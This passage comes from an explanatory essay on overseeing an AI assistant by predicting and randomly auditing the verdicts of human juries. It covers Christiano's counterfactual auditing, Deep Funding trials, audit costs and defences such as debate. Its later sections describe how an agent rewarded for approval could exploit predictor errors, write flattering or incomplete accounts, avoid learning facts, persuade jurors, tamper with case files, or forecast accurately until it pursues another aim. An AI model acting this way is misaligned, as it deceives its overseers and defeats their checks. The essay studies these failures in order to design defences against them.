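The second term, $\pi(1-\pi)$, comes from panel noise. It limits how good the score can be, and the limit depends on how many cases are near-ties. It therefore makes sense to compare the predictor with both this limit and a simple baseline. If juries approve in 60% of cases, always forecasting 60% scores 0.24. If the noise limit is 0.15 and the predictor scores 0.18, the predictor has closed two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the limit.

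That baseline also shows why calibration isn't sufficient. A predictor is calibrated if juries approve in about 70% of the cases where it forecasts 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. The baseline meets this standard by always answering 60%, without telling any two cases apart. Calibration is still worth checking separately, since the agent's caution should depend on how uncertain the verdict is. If juries approve in only 70% of the cases where the predictor forecasts 90%, the agent will be too bold in the cases where people object.

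Comparing approval percentages gives more information than comparing verdicts, because a jury that splits seven to five tells us more than a bare "yes". If $\hat{p}$ is the predicted approval rate, $p$ the true rate and $s$ the share of an $m$-person jury that approves, then

$$E\left[(\hat{p}-s)^2\right] = (\hat{p}-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)\,D}{m}$$

where $D$ is the design effect from discussion. With twelve jurors, $p = 0.55$ and $\rho = 0.1$, panel noise alone produces a typical gap of 21 points. Suppose the predictions differ from such juries' results by 23 points. The squares subtract, leaving a typical error of about 10 points for the predictor itself.

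In practice the developer doesn't know $D$, but can estimate the noise by having two separately drawn juries hear each of several cases and taking half the average squared difference between their approval shares. Jang and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Shin-Kori poll, counting "undecided" as a third answer. Depending on the model, 13 to 29% of the agents' answers would have had to change to match the real panel after the discussion, whereas two samples drawn from the same population would have differed by about 3%.

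The choice of test cases matters as much as the formula. A predictor should predict the verdict better than the jurors' answers from before the discussion, which were almost right in the Shin-Kori poll but would have given the wrong result on five proposals in Dallas. Scoring the cases where opinion changed separately shows whether the predictor has learned anything about deliberation. The developer should also keep whole topics out of training, as Bakker and colleagues did, and include test cases newer than the model's training data, so that it can't have read the answers.

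Finally, the developer should score the predictions for landlords, homeowners and tenants separately, because errors for different groups can cancel in the total. Suppose the model overestimates tenants' approval by 15 points and underestimates everyone else's by 10. If tenants are 40% of the population, the predicted total is exactly right. The errors may not cancel in another case, such as one where mainly tenants object.

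## Checking predictions with randomly chosen real juries

A predictor that does well on the developer's test cases can still do badly once landlords start using the assistant, because they may make requests unlike those the developer thought of. The developer therefore has to keep auditing the predictor by sending randomly chosen live decisions to real juries.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

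The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the basic procedure and called it having a "human in the counterfactual loop". It applies each time an AI system needs human feedback on a decision:

1. The system flips a biased coin that rarely lands heads. Christiano's example is 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions.
2. The system predicts what people would say if the coin landed heads, and acts on that prediction whichever way it lands.
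3. If the coin does land heads, people receive the case and give their real feedback, which can arrive long after the system has acted. The predictor learns from the difference.

Usually no jury is consulted, and the system acts on a prediction of what one would approve. But the cases that go to a real jury are chosen at random, and the predictor has no way to identify them in advance, so it has to treat every case as one a jury might judge. When a jury does judge a case, its decision shows whether the prediction was right.

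The assistant doesn't wait for the feedback, so the people giving it can be slow. Christiano remarked that any group could therefore give the feedback, even a whole democracy, "though there would be a few practical issues". A jury that deliberates for a weekend is a smaller example. The assistant would handle the eviction notice at once, and in rare cases twelve jurors would later hear about the notice and vote.

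Christiano gave two reasons for never setting the probability of consulting people to zero. People who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs data. Forgetting matters little here, since each jury is new and gets a briefing. The need for data matters more, but many copies of an assistant can learn from the same juries, so fewer juries are needed per copy.

The procedure also makes failures easier to trace. If the assistant sends a notice that the public condemns, either the predictor misjudged the jury or a real jury would have approved the notice too. Christiano thought a predictor might even do better than a person approving decisions in a hurry. To test this, the developer could record some decisions, have people deliberate on them at length, and compare how well the AI and a hurried person predicted their conclusions.

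### What the coin guarantees

Suppose the developer audited only decisions made on Mondays. A predictor could learn to be accurate on Mondays and inaccurate for the rest of the week, and the audits would never reveal it. With an unpredictable coin, every decision has the same chance of an audit, so audited decisions differ from the others only by luck. If $e_i$ is the predictor's error on decision $i$, then

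$$E[\,e_i \mid i \text{ is audited}\,] = E[\,e_i\,]$$

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta apply the same reasoning to a market in which traders bet on jury scores. They compare the traders to students who must study every topic because any topic might come up in the exam.

The jury must also reach its verdict without seeing the AI's prediction. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, makes this a separate requirement, because a prediction that influences the outcome can make itself come true. Jurors who read "a jury would probably approve" might go along with it, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

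The guarantee covers average accuracy on the decisions from which the audits were drawn. It doesn't cover next month's decisions if landlords start asking for something new, and the post warns that a model can behave very badly while it is still adjusting. It also doesn't stop a hostile government or another AI from taking control of the jury data, or ensure that training produces a model that only tries to forecast the current case. A model with some other aim could forecast accurately for years and then stop when that served its aim, and audits from the accurate years would not reveal this in advance.

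Like any form of oversight, the procedure also depends on the system cooperating. An agent that could alter the case file before the jury reads it could make the random checks useless.

### Distilled human judgement

In February 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed "distilled human judgement", which uses a small number of human answers to choose among competing predictors. If there are a million questions, a jury might answer 100 of them, and anyone can submit a model that answers all million. The entrants don't know which questions the jury will answer, so they have to do well on all of them. The organisers then find the mixture of models that best fits the jury's answers and use it for the remaining questions.

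For jury verdicts, let $q_k(x)$ be model $k$'s forecast that a jury would approve case $x$, and let $y_j$ be 1 if the jury approved audited case $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. The organisers choose shares $\alpha_k$, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, to minimise

$$\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\, q_k(x_j) - y_j\Big)^2$$

Suppose a jury approves one case and rejects another. Model A forecast approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for them, and model B forecast 0.5 and 0.2. A's total penalty is 0.37 and B's is 0.29. A mixture of 37.5% A and 62.5% B forecasts 0.65 and 0.35, for a penalty of 0.245, which is lower than either model's alone. An early version of the scheme split the prize money in the same proportions, so A's builder would get 37.5% of it.

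The main trial is a project called Deep Funding, which divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. Its jurors see two projects at a time, choose the more valuable one, and say how many times more valuable it is. Each model gives every project a weight $w$, its share of the money. If a juror says that project B is worth $m$ times as much as project A, the model's penalty is

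$$(\ln w_B - \ln w_A - \ln m)^2$$

If a model gives B three times A's weight and the juror says five times, the penalty is 0.26. If the juror says 999 times, the penalty is 33.7, so one extreme answer can add more to the total penalty than a hundred ordinary ones. The organisers later adopted the Huber loss for part of the project. It squares small errors, but its penalty for large errors grows only in proportion to their size.

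Deep Funding also lets people challenge a result. According to Yeung and colleagues, anyone who thinks the market has given a project the wrong weight can bet against it or pay for a jury to evaluate it, and the jury's answer can then replace the market's. They expect few people to pay, because the threat of a jury should discourage manipulation. In the assistant's case, a tenant who thought a notice was unacceptable could request a jury by paying a deposit. The developer would refund the deposit if the jury agreed, because otherwise mainly landlords could afford challenges.

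### What happened in Deep Funding

*deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) reports 611 comparisons made by 51 jurors between December 2024 and March 2025. When two jurors compared the same pair of major Ethereum projects, they agreed 63% of the time. For a more varied set of supporting software, they agreed 89% of the time. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively, but they roughly indicate how accurate any model could be. If jurors split in the same proportion on every pair of major projects, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of them took the majority side, so even a perfect model would match a single juror's choice only about 75% of the time.

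The jurors were worse at saying how much more valuable one project was than another. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by Niemerg, who developed the project's later voting app, reports that the typical answer was 5 times, while the weights that best reconciled everyone's answers implied a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as the coding tool Remix. With that answer included, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding.

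A full trial followed in late 2025, with 30 entries and about 700 comparisons of 45 projects, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The winning model's weights determined how the money was divided. In a parallel market, traders staked over $10,000 on what the jurors would say. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five of them made a profit and three made a small loss.

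In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez found that removing one juror, who had supplied 4% of the 407 comparisons available for training, changed the projects' weights by 34% on average. Removing any other juror changed them by no more than 5.5%. Gasquez also had nine language models compare the projects without seeing any jury data. The resulting weights led the public leaderboard for most of the contest, and adding the jurors' comparisons did not improve them.

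That is encouraging for prediction, but language models are trained on a lot of text about well-known software, and the ones that simulated Korean citizens made large errors on policy questions.

A good leaderboard position also proved an unreliable guide to how well a model would predict juries. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, kwachunling reports that a neural network in the provisional top ten earned no points on the hidden jury data. Luck makes such reversals likely when many models compete on few cases. If thirty models each matched juries 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the best would typically score about 79% on 100 audited cases. The organisers should therefore test the winner on verdicts that were not used to choose it.

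The next round had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and the software they rely on, and it produced a clearer failure. On 3 June 2026 the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the projects. An entrant called Achankun had spent three months reducing an error score from 0.43 to 0.26. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* (2026) records that Achankun then copied the published weights, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing, and reported first place with an error of about 0.00000000005.

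The leaderboard evidently gave no credit for the 48 hidden projects. If the jury thought those projects together deserved 30% of the money, the copied entry's true error would be 0.6, because it would give them 30 percentage points too little and the other projects 30 points too much. Entrants were still waiting for the final ranking when the contest closed on 19 June. Copying would also be a problem with AI juries if the developer scored predictors on public verdicts, so audited cases have to stay secret until the forecasts are in.

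Deep Funding also departs from random auditing in ways a developer shouldn't copy. Yeung and colleagues assume that the evaluated cases are chosen at random when they argue that scores will be unbiased, but their design selects projects with volatile prices or ones that somebody has paid to have evaluated. The voting app shows jurors an AI model's recommendation beside each comparison, so their answers aren't independent of AI predictions. A three-person committee then accepts only judgements with strong written reasons, which favours jurors who write well.

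The trials show that organisers can run such a contest, but there is little evidence yet that the winner predicts unseen verdicts well. An earlier contest is more encouraging about forecasting in general, although no jury deliberated in it. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that eleven models predicted the outcome of a $1.5 million funding round, and that the best had a typical error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing.

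### How many juries, and at what price

Suppose the assistant makes a million decisions and the developer audits 0.1% of them, which takes 1,000 juries. That is enough to estimate the predictor's overall error rate. If its forecast disagrees with the jury in 10% of audits, the rate for all million decisions is probably between 8 and 12%. As with panel size, the total number of decisions hardly matters, so 1,000 juries would do almost as well for a billion. At Christiano's example rate, a million decisions would get only ten juries. Even if the predictor matched all ten, the result would still be compatible with an error rate of 25%.

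Rare faults are much harder to find. Imagine that the predictor goes wrong only when a notice concerns a tenant in hospital, which happens once in 10,000 decisions. The fault then occurs 100 times in the million. The chance of auditing at least one of those decisions is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

The developer has a 90% chance of seeing no sign of a fault that has affected 100 tenants. To have a 95% chance of auditing at least one of their cases, the developer would need an audit rate of about 3%, or 29,500 juries.

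The jurors' time is a small part of the cost. The first Deep Funding jurors typically spent 2.8 minutes on a pair of major projects, but they worked alone. At the pace of the Dallas deliberative poll, about 19 minutes per proposal, twelve jurors would spend nearly four hours between them on each case. At $25 an hour that comes to $95. Recruiting people, paying for travel and moderators, and preparing the evidence cost much more. With the earlier assumptions of $50 per vote and $200 for a briefing drafted by AI, a twelve-person audit costs $800:

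| Audit rate | Juries per million decisions | Cost | Chance of auditing the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | $8,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $800,000 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | $8 million | 63% |
| 3% | 30,000 | $24 million | 95% |

Auditors also need to distinguish prediction errors from chance variation between juries. Suppose 90% of the public would approve of a decision, and votes within a jury have a correlation of 0.1. About 2% of twelve-person juries would still fail to approve it, so 1,000 audits of such decisions would produce about 20 false alarms. Hearing each of those 20 cases again with a new jury would cost $16,000 in total, and on average fewer than one would fail again by chance.

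Paying people doesn't guarantee that they will take part, but relying on goodwill works badly. When the organisers opened the Deep Funding voting app to the public in December 2025, it got about 50 logins, and roughly 20 people completed the process. Niemerg concluded that motivation, more than the app's design, limited the number of jurors.

### Auditing suspicious cases more often

A developer can find rare faults more cheaply by auditing some decisions at a higher rate. Warning signs include a wide range around the predictor's estimate, disagreement between competing models, and a complaint from someone affected. Suppose these signs flag 20,000 of the million decisions, and that 80 of the 100 faulty ones are among them. The developer keeps the same budget of 1,000 juries but gives 500 to the flagged decisions and 500 to the rest:

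| | Decisions | Juries | Audit rate | Faulty decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 500 | 2.5% | 80 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 500 | 0.051% | 20 |

The chance of auditing at least one faulty decision rises from 9.5% to 87%. Reaching 87% by auditing every decision at the same rate would take about 20,000 juries, or $16 million.

The audited cases no longer resemble the full million, however. On average, two of the 1,000 juries would see the fault, which suggests a rate of 0.2% when the true rate is 0.01%. The developer can correct this by weighting each audited case by one over its chance of being audited. If $a_i$ is that chance, $N$ is the number of decisions, and $e_i$ is 1 when the predictor got decision $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

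$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ audited}} \frac{e_i}{a_i}$$

Each flagged case in the sample then stands for 40 decisions and each unflagged case for 1,960. Two flagged faults count as 80, and the unflagged ones add 20 on average, for the correct total of 100. The developer should use the same weights when training the predictor on the audits. Otherwise the predictor will give too much weight to unusual cases.

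With only 500 juries for the ordinary decisions, the estimate of a 10% overall error rate has a typical error of 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. If none of the faulty decisions showed warning signs, their chance of being audited would fall to 5%. Every decision also needs some chance of an audit, because reweighting can't account for a group of decisions that juries never see.

The formula doesn't work for paid challenges because nobody knows in advance how likely a decision is to be challenged. The developer can learn from the verdicts in these challenges but should leave them out of the estimated error rate, unless the coin also picked the case.

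### What an audit can't do in time, or at all

A decision takes effect even if a jury is going to audit it. If the assistant makes a million decisions a month, the hospital fault occurs about three times a day. Even if the first faulty notice went to a jury that reported in six weeks, the assistant would repeat the mistake about 140 times before anyone knew. The audit helps later tenants, but it can't undo evictions that have already happened.

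When harm is hard to reverse, the developer has to act before the jury's verdict. The assistant could hold the notice until a person approves it, or choose the most cautious lawful option when the predictor is unsure. Real juries could also decide the most serious kinds of case in advance. These measures sacrifice some of the speed that makes prediction attractive, so they make sense only for a small share of decisions.

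Privacy is harder to reconcile with random selection. The email about the eviction may mention the tenant's debts or illness, and neither the landlord nor the tenant has agreed to show it to twelve strangers. If landlords can refuse after learning that their case was selected, those with the most to hide will refuse most often. Suppose they withhold 20% of the selected cases and the predictor is wrong in 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate could then be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on how often it was wrong in the withheld cases.

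The developer could ask for consent when landlords sign up, before anyone knows which decisions a jury will see, but this leaves out the tenants. Removing names and changing details protects both landlords and tenants better. But the jury then judges a slightly different case, so someone has to check that the changes don't affect the verdict. That check should include the predictor's forecast for the altered version.

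Some cases are also too technical for jurors to understand. Deep Funding had this problem when it asked maintainers of software projects to compare the components their own projects relied on. Many of the listed components were irrelevant, and almost all the usable answers came from sessions where an organiser guided the maintainers through the task. Short AI-written summaries helped jurors with the easier comparisons, and several felt confident enough to judge projects they might otherwise have skipped.

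A good briefing can help jurors judge an eviction notice. It may not be enough when an agent has rewritten a bank's software or designed a biology experiment, even if the agent doesn't try to deceive anyone. If the jurors can't tell what the agent did, a predictor can forecast their verdict perfectly and still provide no useful oversight. Letting jurors answer "we can't judge this" at least makes the problem visible, and the developer should count those answers instead of replacing the case with an easier one.

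### Keeping up with public opinion

Verdicts also go out of date. Gasquez's notes on *Deep Funding* list changes in jurors' preferences over time as an open problem. Views about AI may change faster than views about software, because people are still getting used to assistants that act for them. A jury that today thinks it rude for an assistant to question a landlord might expect it in five years.

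Continuous auditing catches some of this, since each new jury reflects current opinion. But a rise in the predictor's error rate doesn't show whether the public has changed its mind or landlords have started making different requests. To separate the two, the developer can give the same cases to new juries every year.

Suppose 40 such cases each go to a new twelve-person jury every year, with the same briefing each time. That gives 480 votes a year and costs about $32,000. If votes within a jury correlate at 0.1, the change in average approval from one year to the next has a typical error of about 5 percentage points. A general shift of 10 points would probably show up, but detecting a shift of 3 would take several years of data or more juries. The developer has to keep these cases out of the predictor's training data, or the predictor will repeat the old verdicts.

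When opinion has moved, old verdicts should count for less in training. One rule is to halve a verdict's weight every year, so a verdict from three years ago counts one eighth as much as a new one. Reducing the weights faster keeps the predictor current but makes it noisier, because it has fewer effective votes to learn from. The yearly comparison can help set the rate separately for each subject. Opinion about blunt emails might hardly change in a decade, while opinion about whether an assistant may contact a tenant on its own initiative could change within a year of people seeing it happen.

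## When the AI is rewarded for winning approval

Training rewards the predictor for matching the jury's verdict, whether or not it is favourable, but rewards the agent only when the verdict is favourable. The agent can earn that reward by handling the landlord's request better or by making poor conduct look better to the jurors. It can learn to mislead them without intending to, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

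Suppose jurors learn about the eviction notice from an account that the assistant writes. Let $V(a,m)$ be the share of jurors who would approve of action $a$ after reading account $m$, and let $m^*(a)$ be a complete and accurate account of that action. The developer wants the action with the highest $V(a, m^*(a))$. But training pushes the agent towards the highest $V(a,m)$ over every combination of action and account. With these invented approval rates, the two goals conflict:

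| | Accurate account | Most flattering account |
|---|---|---|
| Send the notice without comment | 40% | 70% |
| Ask the landlord first | 65% | 68% |

The developer would want the assistant to ask before sending the notice, but the assistant scores highest by sending it silently and describing this in the most flattering way. A perfect predictor wouldn't help, since it would correctly predict 70% approval for that option. Random audits wouldn't reveal the problem either if the real jurors read the same flattering account.

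### Picking the best of many

Misleading actions may be rare among the things an agent might do and still dominate what it actually does. Suppose one candidate in 50 wrongly impresses the jury and outscores every honest candidate. If the agent generates $n$ candidates and takes the one with the highest score, the chance that it takes a misleading one is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

That is 2% for a single candidate and 87% for the best of 100.

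A little selection still helps, because the agent also finds better honest candidates. To see both effects, suppose that jurors who knew all the facts would give honest candidates an average approval of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and misleading ones 20%.

| Candidates compared | Chance that the winner misleads | Average approval if jurors knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 49% |
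| 5 | 10% | 58% |
| 10 | 18% | 57% |
| 30 | 45% | 48% |
| 100 | 87% | 27% |

The approval the agent actually receives rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. Training has an effect similar to comparing many candidates, because each round of updates makes high-scoring kinds of action more common.

### Exploiting the predictor's errors

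The simplest way for an agent to win approval that a jury wouldn't give is to find cases where the predictor is wrong. If the predictor mistakenly gives its top score to one candidate action in 50, it looks 98% reliable on randomly chosen candidates. But if the agent takes the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, the predictor is wrong 87% of the time. This is another reason to audit the agent's real decisions.

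Small, common errors do less damage than rare, large ones. Suppose true approval and the predictor's errors are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 100 candidate actions will then look about 35 points better than average but really be about 18 points better.

The standard experiment on this problem is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so that they could check any response cheaply. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When the language model simply picked the best of several responses, the gain in the large model's score fitted the curve

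$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and further optimisation makes it worse.

Later research has mostly confirmed this pattern. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-many methods. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that larger reward models lead to higher true scores and that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more than weaker ones do. A developer who upgrades the assistant will therefore probably have to improve the predictor too.

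A good test score is also weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations distinguished a reward model's accuracy on fixed examples from the performance of a model trained on its scores. A jury predictor might likewise forecast juries well until an agent learns to exploit its mistakes.

### Writing the account and leaving things out

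Even an error-free predictor can't protect jurors from a misleading account. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, in which people judged answers that a model gave before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to check a computer program.

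Training the model raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely raised the share of correct answers. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. Its programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own simple tests but failed on harder inputs.

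These results now look much weaker. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't tell which answers were correct. The language model usually saw only a fragment, and 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran one version of the reading task with a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of the truth. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

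In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that hiding the passage was realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents. That description fits a badly run jury fairly well, though not well-run RLHF. Jurors who see only the assistant's account of the eviction can't tell whether it is true, so they can only reward it for being plausible. The critics' rerun suggests that giving judges the evidence makes honesty a much better strategy.

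*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research showing that raters tend to prefer responses that match their own beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. An assistant trained on a jury's approval might learn to describe its conduct in terms that please most jurors, such as "respecting the landlord's decision".

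The agent can also win approval through what it leaves out of the record. It might phone the landlord because nobody records calls, or split an unacceptable plan into steps that each look harmless. It could even learn to avoid finding things out. If jurors condemn an assistant that knew the tenant was in hospital, an assistant that never opens the tenant's emails will get better verdicts without putting anything false in its account.

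### Advising the jurors

Leike's proposal gives jurors an AI assistant for factual questions, which is helpful if the assistant has no stake in the verdict. If the assistant is the agent whose conduct they are judging, or a copy trained on the same reward, it has an incentive to persuade them to approve. Research on AI persuasion gives some idea of how persuasive it might be.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading language models with human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral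 topic did, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

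An earlier study that Hackenburg led, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. LSE, which co-authored the study, reports in *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) that the most persuasive AI arguments also tended to be the least accurate. So a developer should worry more about an agent that can chat with jurors than about one that can only send them a statement.

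These effects fade, but not soon enough to protect a jury that votes the same weekend. Five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 study, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

An adviser can steer people without being rewarded for it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). At each of several decisions with two defensible answers, a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Jurors' explanations of their votes might therefore not reveal how much an adviser had influenced them.

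It isn't clear that warning jurors would help much. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation gives some protection. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Neither did removing the AI's instruction to persuade, as long as it could still offer facts and counterarguments. The effect dropped sharply only when the AI had to argue without evidence.

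Telling people they are talking to an AI could even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little chance of changing its mind, and were persuaded more.

In all of these experiments, people talked to an AI on their own. A jury also hears from experts and from members who disagree, so the effect on its verdict would probably be smaller, though that would need to be tested.

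### Changing public opinion before the jury meets

An assistant with millions of users could in principle win approval from future juries by changing what the public finds acceptable. For example, it might tell landlords and tenants, whenever the subject came up, that a good assistant does what it is told. A later jury would then be more likely to approve of sending the notice silently, even if the jury was properly drawn and fully informed.

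Models appear able to persuade people in survey experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But participants in such experiments have agreed to sit through an argument about politics, and users of an email assistant have not.

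Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran the more realistic test. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of three chatbots for eight weeks. The first quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second was an ordinary chatbot, and the third was an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, those effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points.

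This is fairly good evidence that assistants can't easily change public opinion in passing. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that strong results in studies have not shown up in real-world use. A one-point shift would matter only in a near-tie. Raising approval from 49.5% to 50.5% would increase the chance that a majority of 501 independent jurors approve from about 41% to 59%, but with twelve jurors the chance would rise by only about three points.

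The same experiment is worrying when jurors have an AI adviser, though. Velez and colleagues are reassured that chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation, but a juror who has to discuss the case with an AI is already in one. If that conversation raised approval of the notice from 45% to 66%, the chance of a majority of twelve independent jurors approving would rise from 26% to 81%.

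### Whether AI influence resembles deliberation

Some influence on jurors is acceptable. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A developer who gives jurors an AI adviser needs a way to tell the two apart. Hewitt and colleagues designed DeliberationBench for this purpose. It compares how people's opinions change after they talk to a language model with how opinions changed in deliberative polls.

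Each of the 4,088 participants rated the proposals on one of 12 topics (65 proposals in all), chatted with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1), and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic, and the rest talked about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views.

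Opinions tended to move the way they had in the deliberative polls. The correlation across proposals was statistically significant for both the political questions and the ones about chatbots. There was no sign of it in the travel group, so just using a chatbot or answering the questions twice can't explain the result. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

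But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, but the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than strangers with opposing views would, but they can't confirm this from their data. An AI adviser might therefore be a reasonable source of information for jurors but a poor substitute for discussion among them.

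Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target. A model could produce the same shifts in opinion as a poll by quite different means, and a model that gave people better information than a poll did might rightly move them in a different direction. For example, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell by 2.6 points in Dallas. A model rewarded for reproducing that fall could learn to argue against the bond with whatever worked, including false claims, and its benchmark score would improve. The correlation is informative partly because nobody had trained the six models to achieve it.

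The benchmark has other limits. All the participants were American, and the polls go out of date. The polls also cover only general policies, so a developer would need new deliberative data to judge an adviser's influence on cases like the eviction notice.

### What the defences can do

Each of the main defences closes a different route to undeserved approval:

| Defence | What it closes | What it leaves open |
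|---|---|---|
| A neutral account that the agent doesn't write | Flattering descriptions | Facts missing from the record |
| Opposing advocates | One-sided argument and some omissions | Facts that neither advocate can find |
| A jury fixed before the agent acts | Gains from changing public opinion | Views that go out of date |
| No contact between agent and jurors | Advice and pressure during deliberation | Jurors' own use of chatbots |
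| Rejecting bad actions without rewarding extra approval | Most of the pressure to find the predictor's errors and to impress jurors | Deception that gets a bad action past the threshold |

The writer of the neutral account should work from a complete log that the agent can't edit. The log should include what information was available to the agent and what it chose not to open. If an AI writes the account, that AI's reward must not depend on the verdict. The predictor has to read the same kind of account during training. Otherwise the agent can still learn phrases that raise its predicted score, even though no real juror will read them.

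Instructing the writer to be accurate seems worthwhile. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Telling a model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead. But an accurate writer can still favour the landlord by choosing which true facts to include.

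**Opposing advocates.** One advocate defends the assistant's conduct and another attacks it, and each can point out what the other has left out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about a story that they couldn't read in full. They were right 84% of the time after hearing two people argue for opposite answers, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate, and their accuracy rose when the debaters were made more persuasive.

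That last result is encouraging, since a lone advocate who becomes more persuasive can become more misleading. But the questions in both experiments had correct answers. Debate should help jurors find out whether the assistant knew about the holiday, but it is still unclear whether it helps them decide how much the holiday matters.

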